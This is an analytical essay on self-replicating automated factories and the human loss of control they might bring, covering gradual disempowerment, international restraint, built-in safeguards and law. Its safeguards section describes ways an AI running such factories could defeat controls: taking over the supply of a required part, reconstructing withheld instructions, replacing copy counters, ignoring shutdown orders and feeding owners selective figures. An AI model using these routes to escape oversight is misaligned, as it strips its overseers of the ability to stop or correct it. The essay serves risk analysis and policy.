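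History gives the idea some support. In *Regimes and Industrialization*, Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen (2020) compared most of the world's countries over 200 years, using measures such as rail freight, energy use and steel production. They concluded that industrialisation is one of the few things autocracies may do significantly better than democracies. However, Cambridge University Press' *Authoritarianism a force unchained* (2022) argues that authoritarian regimes can start growth but are poor at sustaining it, and that the tensions they create often bring them down.

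Both findings could be true, and in a race decided within ten years, a fast start would matter more than long-run performance. But the historical cases involved human workers. An automated industry would depend more on land, permits and electricity, which a government that can override objections may be able to provide faster. It would also depend more on capable AI, which the 200 years of data don't cover.

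### Losing influence without a revolt

People might lose control even if no AI rebelled and no dictator took over. Some AI researchers call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they could not function without people. Once machines do each job better, a company that insists on human managers loses business to one that does not, and an army that waits for human decisions risks losing to a faster one. People could lose control this way without anyone intending it, because each organisation is only trying to keep up with its rivals.

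The changes would also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of that money lobbying for laws that favour it, which increases their profits and pays for more lobbying. A government that taxes those profits has less reason to listen to voters, and it can use AI to influence what they believe. Making every AI obedient would not prevent this, since each one might be doing what its owner asked. The researchers think the loss of influence could become permanent and even lead to extinction, because keeping people alive takes land and energy. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

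Critics answer that people can lose relative power without being harmed. Aristocrats lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, but many lived better than their grandparents because the economy grew. People without jobs could live on income from land, shares and pensions, as retired people do now. Any individual is already helpless against the rest of humanity combined, but the law protects most people most of the time. Some critics add that AIs might have interests that count morally, in which case a world where humans held less power would not necessarily be worse.

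The history of aristocrats supports both sides. British peers mostly kept their estates, while Russian nobles lost theirs after 1917, and many lost their lives. The outcome depended largely on whether those who gained power kept the old laws. Defenders of the disempowerment argument doubt that people could bind much more capable machines by law, since chimpanzees could never have bound us.

They also doubt that ownership would protect people for long if AIs could own property and invest it better than people. Suppose people and AIs each begin with half of all capital, and human capital grows by 30% a year while AI capital grows by 40%. After 15 years people are 51 times richer, but their share has fallen from a half to a quarter. The critics can point to the absolute gain, which matters more for goods that factories can multiply. Their opponents can point to the smaller share, which matters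 more for land, political influence and military power, because people and machines would have to divide these between them.

### Whether any country could hold back

Binder thinks governments would fail if they tried to forbid closure because of its dangers. An automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would be hugely profitable, so sooner or later, he writes, "someone would say yes." If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to the state next door. If the United States refused them and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industry. Even if both refused, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the machines, year after year.

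*Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the chapter of the 1980 NASA study that deals with replication, contains a calculation of how strong the temptation might be. Investors pay for a seed that sells nothing for 20 years while it multiplies a thousandfold. If each factory can then make goods worth its own original cost every year, and the investors' money would otherwise have earned 10% a year, they recover it in

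1.1²⁰ / 1,000 = 0.0067 years,

or about two and a half days. With a hundredth of that productivity, it takes eight months. The calculation assumes that a thousand factories' worth of goods would sell at the old prices, and the chapter itself warns that flooding a market would drive prices down. Even so, a government that wanted to ban the seed would have to resist a very large profit.

The weakest part of Binder's argument is the claim "almost anywhere". Until the loop closes, a permissive country still needs imported parts, some of which have very few suppliers. Buying Into the Singularity discusses how China's lack of EUV machines is widening its gap in computing power. A coalition that controlled such machines could slow a country down considerably, though the country could use older chips instead. But once one country has a closed set of factories, it can sell copies, and a buyer needs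 nothing else from abroad. Export controls can therefore delay the first closure but cannot enforce a permanent ban after it.

Large industry is also hard to hide from satellites, and a small country that broke a ban would need time to become dangerous. If it started with a thousandth of the world's industry, it would need about ten doublings to match everyone else, or ten years at one doubling a year. But satellite images can't show whether a steelworks needs its workers, so inspectors would have to count staff and check trade records. An inspection would be warranted if a country's output kept doubling while it bought fewer and fewer bearings and chips.

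Two equal powers would have much less time. If one broke an agreement undetected for two years, it could have four times the other's industry, but if inspectors caught it after three months, its lead would be only 19%. Frequent inspections could therefore remove most of the reward for cheating, if the other side was ready to respond.

Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, argues that a ban on nanotechnology that is 99.99% effective would leave it to the 0.01% who ignore the ban. He points out that the treaty against biological weapons was violated on a massive scale from the start. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked better, partly because the raw materials are rare. The 0.01% would need about 13 doublings to catch up. That would take two weeks for microscopic machines that doubled daily, making a ban nearly useless, but 13 years for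 factories that doubled yearly. Factories use common materials, as biological weapons do, but they are large and slow to build, like nuclear programmes, so an agreement on factories has better prospects than Jacobstein's argument suggests.

Countries might not sign such a treaty. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that governments will eventually see a rival's runaway AI progress as a threat to their existence, much as they would see a hostile neighbour's nuclear programme. That fear could lead to a race, sabotage or a treaty. The AI 2040 plan aims to delay superintelligence until 2040. It includes what the podcast calls "mutually assured compute destruction", under which American data centres would be located in Mongolia, presumably so that China could destroy them if the United States broke the deal. In November 2026, Forethought published a discussion of whether an American lead in rocket launches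 could make up for China pulling ahead in an industrial explosion. If each country led in one of these fields, each would have something to offer in a deal.

These proposals weaken the claim that restraint must fail, but none of them makes restraint easy. Binder is right that the temptation would not fade. An agreement would have to hold for decades, through changes of government, while every member knew how much it could gain by leaving.

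### Safeguards built into the machines

Engineers have also looked for ways to build machines that cannot multiply without permission. The best-known proposals come from the Foresight Institute, which held a workshop on the subject in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Its guidelines concern molecular machines, but most would also apply to factories. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft the guidelines and endorse them, set them out in full. The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Under the guidelines, designers should also discourage evolution, keep records of every copy, limit the number of copies and encrypt the plans so that any copying error turns them into nonsense.

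The simplest safeguard is to make the machines depend on an imported part or fuel that does not occur in nature, which Jacobstein calls a "vitamin architecture". The NASA team saw such dependence as a weakness to eliminate, but it can give people control. Suppose each new factory needs one sealed controller, and a human-run plant supplies 100 a year. Starting from 100 factories, there could be at most 1,100 after ten years, compared with 102,400 if the number doubled every year without the restriction. A part that wears out every few months gives people more control than one that lasts for decades, because withholding it stops existing factories as well as growth.

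Factories could escape this control by stockpiling the part, stealing it or learning to make a substitute. The NASA chapter suggests that a company might sell infertile "mule" factories, which lack software or a process they need to reproduce, and warns that smugglers would then sell "bootstrap kits" on a black market to restore their fertility. The authors found it hard to see how any government or company could control the technology for long once it had spread.

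The safeguard fails completely if the AI that runs the factories also runs the supply of the part. This could happen without anyone plotting it, because the plant that makes the controllers would face the same pressure to cut costs as every other plant. Its owner might use the same AI to schedule production, check orders and replace the last technicians. People would still own the plant and sign the delivery forms, but they would see only the orders and stock figures that the AI gave them. To keep the safeguard working, a separate organisation would have to make the part without that AI, count deliveries by hand and accept the higher cost.

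Another proposal is to send the instructions from outside. In a broadcast architecture, the machines store no plans. They receive encrypted orders one step at a time and stop when the transmissions stop. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* describes a version in which each machine needs new replication codes that its offspring cannot reuse, and notes that an opponent could modify the machines so that they no longer destroy the codes. A more basic problem for factories is that a broadcast can control simple machines because they cannot work out what to do next. In a closed loop, an AI plans production and solves problems as they arise. It would either send the instructions itself or receive them, and if it received them, it could probably work out any missing ones by examining the machines around it.

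Freitas and Merkle recommend a single source of control for similar reasons, along with instructions that leave little to the machine's judgment. Both measures would make a factory more predictable. But a hacker or a disloyal AI would then need to take over only one control centre, and a factory that follows only detailed instructions cannot repair unexpected faults, as closure requires.

Designers could also limit the number of copies. If each factory may build two others and the line must end after ten generations, one seed can have at most

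2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 descendants.

Human cells have a similar limit on how often they can divide, and cancer cells bypass it. If each factory's counter had a one in a million chance of failing, there would be a 63% chance of at least one failure among a million factories, and the factory with the failed counter could multiply freely. Several independent counters in each factory would make accidents extremely rare, but they would do little against an AI with the tools to replace them, since a factory that can build all its own parts can build a controller without a counter.

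An emergency shutdown order has to reach every machine. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), NASA's catalogue entry for the lunar design, describes the factory as remotely controlled and reprogrammable, so people on Earth could have sent it new orders. Large populations are harder to command. For self-reproducing space probes, the NASA chapter proposes that each probe communicate only with its parent and its offspring, and it calls the problems of tracking and controlling the probes "staggering". If each link in such a chain passed on a stop order 99% of the time, the order would reach 90% of the tenth generation and 74% of the thirtieth. The machines that missed it could then rebuild the population. On Earth, a radio signal could reach every factory directly, and the more likely problem is that an AI would ignore it, or that people who relied on the factories would hesitate to send it.

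All these methods work best against accidents. Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most guidelines and built-in controls. He recommends adding systems that detect and disable rogue replicators, like an immune system, though he warns that someone could turn these systems against their owners. An AI engineer in charge of a closed loop would be the kind of adversary he describes if its goals conflicted with ours. If it had no such goals, the safeguards would still be useful against faults, thieves and careless owners.

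### Law and official policy

In a story by Dyson that the NASA study retells, Congress argues bitterly over a self-reproducing solar robot. It finally licenses the robot to multiply across the western states, on the condition that each machine keep a record of the original landscape and restore it if the machine leaves.

Actual legislation has been more limited. In May 2003, the US House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that called for a review of whether self-replicating machines needed safety standards, including rules on encryption and on releasing them into nature. Freitas and Merkle report that the final law called only for a one-time study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible. Neither version covered factories of ordinary size.

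More recent rules affect separate parts of the loop. The Netherlands has refused to license EUV exports, which limits who can make advanced chips. In 2026, according to Binder, the American government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 days after its release because of its hacking abilities. The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation covers machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning, but it addresses the risk of injury, not how many machines a machine can build.

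The Chinese and American governments have both encouraged robot production. China's 2025 government work report listed "embodied AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, among the future industries the government would foster. The American AI Action Plan of the same year promised support for advanced manufacturing and told officials to identify supply problems facing American robot makers. Solving those problems would make robots cheaper and the United States less dependent on foreign suppliers, but it would also leave outsiders with fewer parts they could withhold to restrain American factories.

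A law on autonomous production would first have to define what it regulates, and "self-replicating" is a poor test. Foresight Institute's *Self replicating machines and risk* compares a tiny factory that builds things from raw chemicals with one that only snaps ready-made blocks together. The second is much simpler, so it is easier to make self-replicating, but it can do perhaps a tenth as much. Similarly, a ban on robots that build robots would cover an assembly line that depends on thousands of suppliers but exempt a nearly closed industry that still bought one kind of sensor. Regulators would learn more from a list of the parts and repairs each industry still needed from outsiders, and from knowing whether people or an AI controlled the supply.
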